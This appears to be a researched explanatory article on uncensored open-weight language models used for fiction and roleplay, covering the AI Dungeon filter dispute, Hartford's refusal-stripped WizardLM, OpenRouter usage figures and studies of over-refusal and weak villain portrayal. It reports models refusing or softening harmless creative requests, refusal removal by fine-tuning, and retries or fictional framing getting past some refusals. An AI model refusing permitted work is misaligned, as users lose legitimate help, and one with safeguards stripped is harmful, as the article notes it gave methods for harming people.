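# Uncensored open-weight models for fiction and roleplay: uses, effects and regulation

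## What are uncensored models, and why did people start making them?

An uncensored model is a language model that someone has altered so that it rarely refuses a request. People make one from an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights (the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes) so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, whereas ChatGPT's users can reach the model only through OpenAI's servers and cannot alter it. The practice began partly among players of interactive fiction who wanted sexual, violent or morally dark stories that commercial systems blocked, refused or softened.

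### One request, several kinds of model

Suppose a novelist wants a murder scene. A lighthouse keeper kills his brother, the killer tells the story, and he feels no remorse.

Every language model starts out as a base model. The developer trains it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The model learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token, and it writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. A base model hasn't been trained specifically to follow instructions or to refuse them. If a novelist types an instruction to write a grim scene, the model may well respond with another writing exercise, since lists of exercises are common on the web. If the novelist instead types the first paragraph of the scene, the model will continue in roughly the same vein, as grim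 as the opening.

Post-training is all the training that comes after this. It teaches the model to follow instructions, so the novelist can ask for the scene directly. It includes preference tuning, which pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer, whether or not the request raises a safety concern. If raters like warmth and tidy endings, the model may end the scene with the keeper weeping over the body. Post-training also includes safety tuning, which teaches the model to refuse or soften content that the developer considers harmful. The model may then decline to write the scene, or write a quarrel between the brothers instead of the killing. If the developer's policy allows murder in a novel, such a refusal is an over-refusal.

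People can address this in an open-weight model by training it further on data of their own choosing, which produces a fine-tune. A model fine-tuned on crime novels would tend to write the keeper the way crime novels write killers. An uncensored version of the assistant would comply with the request, but quite possibly in the same prose as before, including the remorse, because removing refusals does not by itself teach a model to write a murderer.

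### How roleplay works

Much of the fiction written with these models is roleplay, in which the user and the model speak and act as characters. The model keeps no memory between messages, so a chat program sends it the story again at every turn. The model card of *Pygmalion 7B*, an early roleplay model built on Meta's LLaMA, gives the order of the text: a few sentences describing the character, the dialogue so far, the user's new message, and finally the character's name followed by a colon. The model predicts what comes after the colon, which becomes the character's reply.

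All of this has to fit into the model's context, the limited number of tokens it can consider at once. According to NovelAI's *Models*, a catalogue from a subscription service for AI-written stories, the company's 2021 model Sigurd had room for 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. An event such as a stabbing could drop out of the context within a few pages. NovelAI's 2026 model Xialong has room for 28,672 tokens, and the program lets a story reach 36,864 before trimming it back. Writing programs also work around the limit. KoboldAI, a free browser-based program, has a Memory field for facts that should stay in context, and World Info entries on people and places that it adds when they come up in the story.

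The model can run on a home graphics card, on an ordinary processor, which is slower, or on someone else's computer. KoboldAI's users could use Google's hardware through its Colab service or connect to a paid provider. In *The KoboldAI Horde*, the programmer dbzer0 described a server that passes writing requests from people without powerful computers to volunteers who have them.

Where a model runs affects who can read the stories people write with it. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that developers cannot monitor what people ask a model that runs on their own computers. This privacy makes misuse hard to detect, but it is also a large part of the appeal, for reasons that go back to a dispute over a game.

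### The AI Dungeon dispute

In December 2019, the Utah startup Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a game in which a player typed an action and a language model wrote what happened next. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the game first ran on a model that OpenAI had released openly. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and rented out. OpenAI made most customers filter out profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it did not require this of Latitude. Some players came to love how fluently the game wrote about sex. Others complained that actions such as trying to mount a dragon led to sexual content they hadn't asked for.

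On 26 April 2021, without telling players, Latitude switched on a test filter against sexual content involving minors. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that players began to see an error message instead of the next passage, and that Latitude didn't explain why until the following day. The filter was so crude that a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could set it off. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player describes playing a mother who could no longer hug her children goodbye before work because the game blocked the action.

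Concerns about privacy made players angrier. Latitude's staff could read private stories that the filter had flagged, and if a flag looked correct, they might also read the player's other stories. In the same weeks, a security researcher revealed a flaw, since fixed, that had exposed players' stories to outsiders. The players Vice interviewed accepted that Latitude had a duty to moderate, but they objected to a stranger reading something close to a diary because a filter that could mistake a laptop for a child had flagged it.

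Wired and Latitude give different accounts of who first raised the problem. Wired reported that OpenAI found the material through a new monitoring system and demanded immediate action. In AI Dungeon's later apology, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude writes that it learned of the stories and raised them with OpenAI itself. OpenAI then gave it a choice between building a filter in very little time and adopting OpenAI's own, which would have blocked all sex and fantasy violence. Either way, Latitude depended on OpenAI, its only supplier. Latitude also admits that its own fine-tuning data contained unsafe material and that automatic bans hit innocent players. Some players lost their accounts over passages the model had written.

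Latitude ended the manual reviews in August 2021. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes that month's arrangement, which would send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models so that players could continue, though more slowly. According to the game's current guidebook, AI Dungeon never moderates unpublished single-player stories, though it still limits what the model will generate about the sexual exploitation of children.

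### The models players built instead

An alternative already existed. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had set out to reproduce GPT-3, had published two GPT-Neo models on 21 March 2021, five weeks before the filter. According to the group's anniversary history, EleutherAI (2021), the models had sat on its hard drives for months and nobody expected much interest in them. The group wanted outsiders to be able to study large models, partly for safety research, and its history does not mention adult fiction.

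Disaffected players still had a use for them. NovelAI announced a story service built on GPT-Neo, and a reporter for Utah Business watched its chat server go from empty to more than 6,000 members in a few days. The service must have launched in June 2021, although NovelAI's catalogue gives June in one place and 16 July in another. NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the open beta on 16 June, and the catalogue gives the same day for the first release of the company's second model.

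KoboldAI was the do-it-yourself counterpart, and it could import a player's old AI Dungeon adventures. Its list of community models included Janeway, trained on some 2,210 ebooks, mostly science fiction and fantasy; a model that imitated AI Dungeon; and Erebus, made for erotica. A hobbyist's annotated list, *Favorite Old Models*, describes Erebus as a common recommendation before Pygmalion took over. Pygmalion was built for conversation with characters and was first uploaded on 7 January 2023, according to the files of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-6b* (2023). People kept turning to less restricted options because of filters elsewhere. 404 Media later described roleplayers leaving Character.AI and Replika, two companion chatbot services, for sites with looser rules, and quoted one who liked dark material because "not every story is sparkles and fun".

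Almost none of these early makers had to remove refusals, because they were fine-tuning base models, which had never learned to refuse. The censorship that players complained of in 2021 came from a separate filter between them and the model, but by 2023 it was trained into the model itself.

### Hartford's essay

In early 2023 volunteers began turning base models into free imitations of ChatGPT. Eric Hartford's May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* explains how these imitations also learned to refuse requests. The volunteers trained their models on questions and answers, and the answers usually came from ChatGPT. Where ChatGPT had refused, the new model learned to refuse too, and even picked up the wording. Hartford gives an example from the training data of a model called WizardLM. The prompt asks the model to play a spy and hide the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success.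 The recorded answer is a refusal to assist with espionage.

Hartford, a programmer whom Microsoft had laid off the year before, retrained WizardLM without the refusals. *update license*, a licence correction by a user named Ezi (2023), shows that his first version was on Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, by 11 May. The essay defends the result, but Hartford concedes at the outset that it is "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions. His four-part case concerns models that people run for themselves.

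**Cultural plurality.** Hartford writes that ChatGPT has the values of American popular culture with a progressive lean, and that no single set of values is correct. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model." *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) supports part of this criticism. It argues that the large providers' methods produce one set of values for all contexts, and blames post-training at least as much as the original training text. Hartford's remedy is more doubtful. A reader asked under the essay how he could identify "biased" answers for deletion without adding his own bias, and the page shows no reply. Deleting refusals also produces a model that goes along with whoever is typing, rather than one that reflects the values of a particular group, such as Muslims or Republicans. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) starts from the same complaint but proposes building systems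 that can represent many sets of values, which would take much more work.

Hartford's main example of a legitimate use is the novelist whose characters rape, torture and murder, as they do in *Game of Thrones*. He adds erotic roleplay, which he calls legal and legitimate whatever others think of it, and curiosity, such as wanting to know how a bomb works. One commenter replied that the talk of justice was cover for erotic roleplay, which is a little unfair, since the essay lists "sexy stories" among its aims. The better objection is that a novelist needs a convincing bomber but seldom a working bomb, and removing refusals across the board makes a model more willing to help with both. *Uncensored Chatbots Provoke a Fracas Over Free Speech* (Thompson, 2023) reports that Hartford's model declined to explain how to build a bomb when The New York Times tested it, but gave several methods of harming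 people and detailed instructions for using drugs.

Hartford argues from ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He writes that his toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so a program on his own machine should not argue with him. He accepts that users are responsible for what they do with the output. His follow-up post, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, printed objections that he had asked GPT-4 to generate. One was that a toaster has no far-reaching effects on society, while a model can help a hate group spread its ideas. The generated counter-argument was that the law should punish misuse and leave the tool alone. Yannic Kilcher, a co-founder of the volunteer chatbot Open Assistant, similarly told Thompson that ten thousand fake news articles on his hard drive hurt nobody until he gets one published. This argument is strong for private fiction,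 since the only reader is the person who asked for it. It is much weaker for instructions, which can do damage without being published.

Hartford also argues for composability, meaning that anyone who wants to add their own values to a model needs one that follows instructions and has no values built in. He wrote in his model card, QuixiAI's *WizardLM 13B Uncensored*, that the model was released so that alignment "of any sort" could be added later. Within weeks, the researcher Nathan Lambert took up the point in Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*. He granted that this order resembles the method of the AI company Anthropic, which first trained a model to be helpful and then to be harmless, but he doubted that the uncensored models shared the spirit of that work. He thought the open community was still at the first step and lacked the tools for the second, and that people would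 put the half-finished models into products anyway. A commenter replied that it was already too late to control any of this, and that he and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, would agree on very little about what counts as harmful.

Hartford also thought the spread of such models was inevitable, and in his interview with Thompson he compared it to the arrival of the printing press. He may well have been right, but a person can accept that prediction and still think a particular release is unwise. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the worry about these chatbots "completely legitimate", and then asked what remedy would suit a society that prizes free speech. Open Assistant's volunteers could not agree on a remedy. Their first safety system blocked legitimate questions, and some of the project's leaders pushed for moderation while other people in the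 project wanted no limits.

### Three things people call "uncensored"

The word "uncensored" is loaded. Reboot's *AI Alignment Is Censorship* defends it in its broadest sense, arguing that all alignment is control over content and that calling it "alignment" flatters the companies. On that view hardly any assistant is uncensored, since even Hartford's kept whatever behavior it had learned from the ChatGPT answers left in its training data. In everyday use, people apply the word more loosely, to models with quite different histories.

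Some uncensored models, like Erebus, are trained on erotic stories to write adult fiction, which leaves them strongly biased towards erotic material. KoboldAI warns in its model list that a sister model, Shinen, is unsuitable for tamer stories for this reason. If asked to write the lighthouse murder, such a model is more likely to drift into sex than to refuse.

Others are general assistants with their refusals removed, like Hartford's WizardLM. These are uncensored models in the strict sense, and they are the ones *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) studies as "safety-modified". The change applies to any subject on which the original would have refused, not just fiction. Some refusals usually remain, as with the bomb question.

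Some are permissive models that nobody has altered since the developer released them. In 2024 commenters on Hacker News, including andy99, discussed a post that described Meta's Llama 3 as "not very censored". One recalled that its predecessor, Llama 2, had early on refused to write poetry on the ground that it was improper. NovelAI now sells access to GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, without fine-tuning it, alongside Xialong, a storytelling fine-tune of the same model. A subscriber can try the lighthouse scene on both. A rule aimed at models whose safety training has been removed would not cover either one.

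## Who uses them, and for what?

Nobody has counted the people who use uncensored models. Many run them at home, where no company keeps a record, and most research covers broader topics, such as open-weight models in general or fiction written with any chatbot. The largest source of data is OpenRouter, a company that routes requests from people and apps to hundreds of language models, both open-weight and closed.

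### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a joint study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. The researchers had records of which model handled each request, when, and how many tokens went in and out, but they never saw the prompts or replies. To learn what people were doing, they used labels that OpenRouter produces for about 0.25% of prompts and replies with a Google classifier. The classifier processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and returns topics such as "Roleplaying Games", each with a confidence score. The researchers ignored topics that scored below 0.5. The sample comes from users who agreed to share data in exchange for lower prices, and consistent labels go back only to May 2025.

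Roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming came second with 15 to 20%. The roleplay category includes character chat, interactive stories and games, but not prompts that Google classifies as books and literature, so the 52% doesn't cover all fiction.

Within roleplay, nearly 60% of tokens were tagged as roleplaying games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult material. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that people use the models less for casual chat than as "structured roleplaying or character engines". The tags are weak evidence for this because the classifier saw only 1,000 characters of text. A roleplay program usually sends the character description first, so the classifier may see little more than a name, a personality and some rules of play, which look like a game even if the roleplay later turns sexual.

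Tokens are also a poor guide to the number of people. Because the program sends the story again at every turn, OpenRouter counts the same opening page with every reply, and a few heavy users can account for more tokens than many occasional ones. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) examined 573,453 English-language conversations from a free website that ran on OpenAI's closed models in 2023 and 2024, and whose users had agreed to publication. About 34% of the conversations involved a request for fiction, but 2% of the fiction users accounted for more than 80% of those conversations. When only one conversation per user was counted, the share involving a request for fiction fell to 7.1%.

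### The move away from closed models

In May 2025, closed models still handled most of the roleplay on OpenRouter. By late that year they had lost their majority.

| Models handling roleplay | May 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight, made outside China | 22% | 43% |
| Open-weight, made in China | 8% | about 15% (the remainder) |

Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract roleplayers because they have fewer content filters and are easier to adapt to a character. That is plausible, but the researchers had no way to ask users for their reasons, and price could also explain their data. One popular DeepSeek model cost users an average of 39 cents per million tokens, against $1.96 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a person who resends a long story hundreds of times will notice the difference. Closed models also kept 42% of roleplay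 use, so a great many roleplayers either never ran into the filters or put up with them.

### How much of it is adult content?

If roleplay is 52% of open-weight tokens and 15.4% of roleplay is adult, then adult roleplay is roughly 8% of open-weight use (0.52 × 0.154 ≈ 0.08).

The 15.4% figure is a rough estimate and probably too low. It covers roleplay on both closed and open-weight models, so if closed models block more sexual content, the open-weight share must be higher. The classifier also misses any story that turns sexual after its first 1,000 characters. The PDF of the study counts Google's "Adult" tag as roleplay, but the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues lists adult material as a separate category, in which case the 52% may leave some of it out. Gupta and colleagues classed 27% of their fiction conversations as sexually explicit, although their classifier missed nearly a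 third of the explicit conversations in a hand-checked sample. Their website needed no account, which may have drawn people who wanted to test the limits.

The biggest gap in the data is use at home. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that the models people run themselves are most often small, and that OpenRouter's data include none of this use. A hobbyist on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum about running models on one's own machine, calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. That was a batch job, with no sign that it involved fiction, but it shows how much text one person can process on a home computer without it appearing in OpenRouter's data.

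### Open-weight use is not uncensored use

None of these figures measures uncensored models specifically, because the study counts both an unaltered DeepSeek model and a hobbyist's version with the refusals removed as open-weight. Unaltered models clearly dominate. DeepSeek's models handled 14.37 trillion tokens over the year, Alibaba's Qwen models 5.59 trillion and Meta's Llama models 3.96 trillion, and all ten of the largest open-weight developers on OpenRouter were companies. Much of the roleplay there must run on general-purpose models that happen to be permissive enough for the story.

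OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* is consistent with this, since its top three models in December 2026 are all general-purpose Chinese ones. But OpenRouter ranks the models by total use, including coding, so the list doesn't show which ones roleplayers prefer.

The 52% is also out of date. By June 2026, the platform was handling about 250 trillion tokens a month, according to *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) by the investment research firm Sacra. At that rate, it handles as many tokens as the entire study covered, 100 trillion, in about twelve days. Chinese open-weight models account for more than half of the monthly total. Sacra credits the growth to developers moving easier tasks to cheaper models, and those tasks are unlikely to be mostly roleplay.

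No one seems to have published a new breakdown by topic, but OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* offers indirect evidence. In May 2026 the page listed eighteen roleplay apps with a combined total of about 63 billion tokens, led by Janitor AI with 31.2 billion and SillyTavern with 8.53 billion. The page gives no period for these totals, but even if they cover a single day, they amount to less than 1% of a day's traffic at the June rate. In late 2025, roleplay on open-weight models alone made up about a sixth of OpenRouter's traffic (52% of roughly a third). The comparison is loose because the ranking leaves out anyone who connects without a listed app. Still, roleplay's share of the platform's traffic has very likely fallen a lot, even if the number of roleplayers hasn't.

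The closest evidence on uncensored models themselves is what their users write to each other. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, written between March 2023 and January 2025. They report that people there used uncensored fine-tunes for purposes ranging from horror stories to erotic roleplay. Members complained of "paternalistic" filters, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". They also had reasons unrelated to content: online services changed without notice and broke their work, and they didn't want to send private text to a company. But they found local models hard to install and generally weaker than closed ones. The study doesn't estimate how common each reason was, and it covers a forum of enthusiasts, who are probably more technical than the average person who wants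 dark fiction.

### Novelists

A novelist writing the lighthouse murder might ask a model for three versions of the killing in the brother's voice and keep only two sentences. Or she might have it play the killer while she questions him, to hear how he justifies himself. If the model refuses or gives the killer a conscience, she has to find another model or write the scene on her own.

Authors AI's *How authors are (really) using AI* cites a May 2025 survey by the book-marketing company BookBub, in which about 45% of more than 1,200 authors used AI, most often for research. That figure would include both an author who checks the date of a shipwreck with ChatGPT and one who drafts torture scenes with a model on her own machine, so it is weak evidence of demand for uncensored models.

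The best-documented individual is Coral Hart, a romance writer whom The New York Times profiled in February 2026. According to the article, which is excerpted in the blog post *A.I. Use Case* (2026), Hart found that some programs refused to write explicit scenes because their rules forbade it, while others, including xAI's Grok and NovelAI, wrote graphic sex that often lacked emotional nuance. Hart is not a typical novelist. The Decoder's *Human writers face an impossible race against chatbots* puts her output at more than 200 novels in a year, with the help of models such as Claude. The A.V. Club's *Generative AI is doing a number on the romance novel market* adds that she runs a business coaching other people to write books this way, which gives her a reason to make it sound productive.

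Better evidence may be slow to come, because authors have good reasons to keep quiet about using AI. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports on a 2025 survey of 258 published novelists, of whom 39% said that generative AI had already cut their income and 85% expected it to do so in future. An author who admits to using it risks angering colleagues like these and perhaps losing sales. The Decoder quotes Elizabeth Ann West, whose company publishes only AI-generated novels: "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine."

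Many people who write fiction with a model aren't drafting a book. Gupta and colleagues found that 49% of the fiction conversations were fanfiction, which borrows characters from existing stories. Some users asked for nearly the same story repeatedly, in some cases for months. In more than 30 conversations, one user asked for a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage. The user changed a detail or two each time. The researchers argue that such people are readers as much as writers, since they request a story and then read it themselves, but acknowledge that they don't know whether anyone else saw the results. If they are right, the working novelist in Hartford's essay represents only a small part of the demand, and a reader who wants a particular dark story, unlike an author, complains that she can't get it or can't get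 it in the form she likes.

### Tabletop players

In a tabletop roleplaying game such as *Dungeons & Dragons*, one person, the game master, describes the world and plays everyone the other players meet, including the villains. A model can do this job for someone who has no group to play with. It can also help a human game master prepare, for example by writing a sermon for a cult leader the players will meet. A campaign may include massacres, slavery or torture, and villains who are too easily talked down spoil the session.

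Research on these games has so far looked at ordinary assistants and at questions other than censorship. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026) follows the group behind the podcast *Adventure AI*, who used ChatGPT to assist their game master. It examines how the players divided the creative work with the chatbot, how far they treated it as a person and what they thought of its ideas.

*CriticaLLM* (2026) lets a language model run the whole game, with a separate judge component that rejects actions that break the rules or don't fit the story. In a survey after play, every player reported at least one rejection, and most of the rejections were justified. All the players liked how the enemies behaved, which the researchers credit to having the model reason about what the enemies should do. But most felt that their choices barely changed the story, and most said the model often misunderstood what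 they were trying to do. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between two of their goals, keeping the plot coherent and letting players take it somewhere new.

Removing refusals would not help with that problem, though it would help a group whose model refuses to play a villain. There is no good count of such groups. The roleplaying-games tag in the OpenRouter study can't be used to count them because it doesn't separate dungeon crawls from romantic roleplay.

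### Adult roleplay

Adult roleplay usually begins with a character and a situation, and the user then plays opposite the character, often as themselves. The most detailed evidence comes from Character.AI, a closed platform where users write and share character descriptions. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,468 of the most popular descriptions, a random sample of 1,000, and 2,078 Reddit posts about the platform. It found that 63% of the popular descriptions set up an intimate relationship with the user, from a marriage to a secret crush. Of the popular descriptions that gave a gender, 87% included a man.

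Many of these stories are dark in the way that popular romance novels often are. Among the popular descriptions, 26% involved an imbalance of power, usually in the character's favor, 22% involved violence or abuse, and 18% gave the character an obsessive attachment. These themes were less common in the random sample, at 16%, 12% and 9% respectively. About 8% of the popular descriptions featured the mafia or other organised crime. The language was seldom very graphic.

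The character descriptions show what their creators wanted, not what happened in the conversations. Character.AI's users also included teenagers when the researchers collected the data. The Reddit posts help explain why some people leave for less restricted models. One user complained that new filters blocked even cuddling and kissing. Others wanted to explore sexual interests such as bondage, or to feel loved by a partner for the first time. But some complained that characters turned sexual or violent against their wishes, as some AI Dungeon players had found years before. For these users, a model that never refuses is no improvement unless it also matches its replies to the kind of story they are telling.

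Members of r/LocalLLaMA defended erotic roleplay to one another as a useful outlet and a safer alternative to conventional pornography. Lee and colleagues report this as the users' view. Testing it would require evidence about effects, which a forum can't provide.

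## How does safety tuning affect dark characters and scenes?

Safety tuning could spoil a murder scene by making the model refuse to write it or soften it. Researchers have counted refusals for years, though rarely in fiction. Softening is harder to measure because someone has to decide how evil the character was meant to be.

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Part of the explanation is the training examples. In preference tuning, each example pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to produce the chosen one. *SAFER* (2025), a study of the models that score answers for safety, includes two such pairs about games and fiction. In one, a user asks how to stab an enemy in the back in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the chosen answer gives tips. In the other, a user asks for a story about a character with offensive traits and a French accent.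 The rejected answer introduces a boastful Frenchman called Monsieur LeMaxime, while the chosen answer declines to write such a character because the portrayal might hurt people. Enough examples like the second would teach a model to refuse requests for unpleasant characters.

The stock wording of refusals adds to the problem. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only how the safety examples answered dangerous requests. One version of each model learned from a stock apology followed by a reason, as in most of the original examples. A second learned from the reason alone, and a third from a reason that named the particular act requested. Kim and Kim then asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. On one set of these questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39%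 when trained on apologies with reasons, 71% when trained on reasons alone, and 80% when the reasons named the act. On two sets of truly dangerous requests, all three versions complied at most 6% of the time. Kim and Kim conclude that the stock phrase teaches a model to react to surface cues. They did not study fiction in particular, but murder scenes contain many such cues.

How often a model refuses harmless requests depends heavily on who made it. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones and found refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. These rates were almost unrelated to how often the models complied with harmful requests (correlation −0.03). Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the toxic ones, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.70%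 and complied with 11.70%.

These were general requests and mostly older models, so the figures don't give a refusal rate for fiction in late 2026. They do weaken one argument for removing all refusals, since a developer can evidently make a model that rarely refuses harmless requests without making it comply with many harmful ones. They are also consistent with the popularity of unaltered Chinese models among roleplayers, since Meta's Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless requests, about fourteen times Qwen's rate.

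### Refusals in creative work

Current models still block some innocent story work. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested them on designing interactive narratives, stories whose course the audience can change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked four prompts as "violative cyber content", and blocked them again on several further attempts. Two of the prompts asked for puzzles, one for a system of game rules and one for a plot to fit an existing outline. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, which graded the answers, declined to grade a puzzle that another model had written.

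The block affected only four of the at least 44 text and code prompts given to Fable 5, fewer than one in ten, and the model still came second in the overall ranking. The label also suggests that the block came from an anti-hacking filter outside the model. If so, the cause was more like the AI Dungeon filter that wrongly flagged a mention of an 8-year-old laptop than anything the model learned in safety tuning.

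Other refusals in the benchmark had nothing to do with harm. Several models would not fill in the missing parts of a half-finished design. Asked about a player character's childhood fear of bananas, one replied that inventing the details "would just be making things up". It had presumably learned not to fabricate facts, which helps when answering factual questions but gets in the way of writing fiction. Koenitz and colleagues solved this by telling the model that it was a narrative designer inventing content. Trying again or stating that the content was fictitious overcame some of the safety refusals.

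*Beyond Compliance* (Qin, Fan and Zhu, 2026) examined whether a refusal could make writers think about when to use AI at all. Twenty-two creative writers each brought three requests from work in progress to a GPT-4o chatbot set up to refuse every one. The requests were innocuous and the refusals deliberate, so the study does not measure over-refusal.

One writer had planned to adjust whatever text the model supplied, but decided after a refusal to look for more material first. Others found refusals a nuisance, especially when their ideas were already clear. One said that a refusal at that stage "will affect my enjoyment", while another expected to give up more easily if it came at the beginning. The writers generally wanted an explanation and alternatives. Those who regarded the model as a tool disliked being scolded by it.

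A novelist who asks a model for a dark scene may well be scolded. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 200 harmful prompts and found that most models justified their refusals by calling the request wrong rather than by citing a company's rules. However, that study used harmful prompts, Qin and colleagues used a chatbot that filtered out sexual and violent content, and neither study observed a model refusing a novelist's murder scene. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* also points out that a model can fail to comply without refusing, by quietly treating the request as harmless.

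### Answers that pass as compliance

Refusal counts can miss unhelpful answers that aren't outright refusals. In an exchange in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a user asks how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game to win the round. The model replies that the question "requires a careful response". One of its three suggestions is to sacrifice one of the player's own cities, and it warns that such moves might violate policies on violence. The answer gives the player little help with obliterating a city, but the language model that checked for refusals recorded it as normal.

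Stories by language models have a similar tilt even when nobody asks for anything dark. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) maps the relationships between characters in science-fiction stories and finds that models write close-knit groups of friendly characters with sparse hostile ties, whereas human writers create denser networks of enemies. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that generated stories tend to be very positive in feeling and low in intensity. These findings concern what models write by default, so they don't show whether a model can write cruelty when a novelist asks for it.

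### The missing schemers

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from existing fiction. They had a language model sort characters into four moral levels, and picked 200 from each. The levels were paragons, such as Jean Valjean of *Les Misérables*; characters who are flawed but good; egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm; and villains, such as Joffrey of *Game of Thrones*. They gave each model they tested a character's profile and a scene, and told it to play the part as an expert actor.

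Other language models then rated the result for character fidelity. They looked for every place where the character's words, actions or thoughts clashed with the listed traits, and gave each flaw a severity from 1 to 5. The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T

where D is the sum of all the severities, Dm is the worst single flaw and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the fact that a longer part offers more chances to go wrong.

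Suppose the lighthouse keeper speaks six times and the raters find three flaws, of severity 2, 2 and 1. Then D is 5 and Dm is 2, so the score is 5 − 2.5 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. One more flaw of severity 1 would raise D to 6 and lower the score to 2.7.

| Moral level | Average fidelity | Share of portrayals in the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | 23.6% |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | 46.3% |
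| Egoists | 2.71 | 27.5% |
| Villains | 2.62 | 2.6% |

The gap between paragons and egoists is therefore modest, equal to about one minor flaw per character, or to what three or four extra turns of dialogue would add to a score. Most of the fall comes between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists, and every model that Yi and colleagues list scored lower on the egoists. The pattern held whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing the character. Letting a model reason before it answered did not help, and slightly lowered the average scores for every character type except paragons.

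An example from Yi and colleagues shows the kind of flaw behind the averages. The fairy queen Maeve, a practised manipulator, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and calculating king. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange in which each probes the other for weakness. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he shoves her and threatens to send her home in pieces. The raters deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's. Divided between the two characters, the difference comes to roughly two points of fidelity each. That is about four times the average gap between paragons and egoists, so the example is evidently starker than most.

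The example is still useful because Claude's scene is the more violent of the two but leaves out the deceit. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than plain aggression, and some of their scores support this. Among the villains, hypocritical, deceitful and selfish characters drew some of the heaviest penalties, while Begbie, the violent and impulsive brawler of *Trainspotting*, drew one of the lightest. If they are right, a model could write the lighthouse keeper beating his brother to death but fail at the next morning's scene, in which he calmly helps the constable search for the body.

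### One model before and after preference tuning

Comparing characters can show that models play villains less faithfully, but to find out which stage of training is responsible, researchers need to compare the same model at two points in its training. Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, a broader study of what makes a character hard to play.

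One study used profiles of 211 characters, 109 from well-known films and series and 102 newly invented. GPT-4o classified 106 as moral and 105 as immoral, and human annotators agreed with it 90% of the time on a sample of 40 profiles. Five open-weight models then played the characters in single-question interviews and in longer scenes, where three characters spoke over 18 turns, and GPT-4o scored the results. Scores differed little between famous and invented characters or between profile layouts, but every model's scores varied with the characters' morality. In the longer scenes, where average scores ran from roughly 19 to 45, those with mostly immoral characters scored between 5.89 and 9.22 points lower.

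Models reproduced traits such as extraversion about equally well for good and bad characters, but their scores fell most steeply when the immoral content concerned a character's goals and moral values. A model might therefore keep a murderous lighthouse keeper's gruff voice but leave out his reason for killing.

To compare stages of training, Jun and colleagues used OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, publishes intermediate versions. They tested one version that had been trained on example answers to follow instructions, and the next version, which had also gone through preference tuning.

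| Scores in the longer scenes | Before preference tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moral characters, overall | 19.70 | 25.42 |
| Immoral characters, overall | 15.37 | 17.79 |
| Moral characters, fidelity | 15.88 | 16.67 |
| Immoral characters, fidelity | 13.44 | 7.01 |
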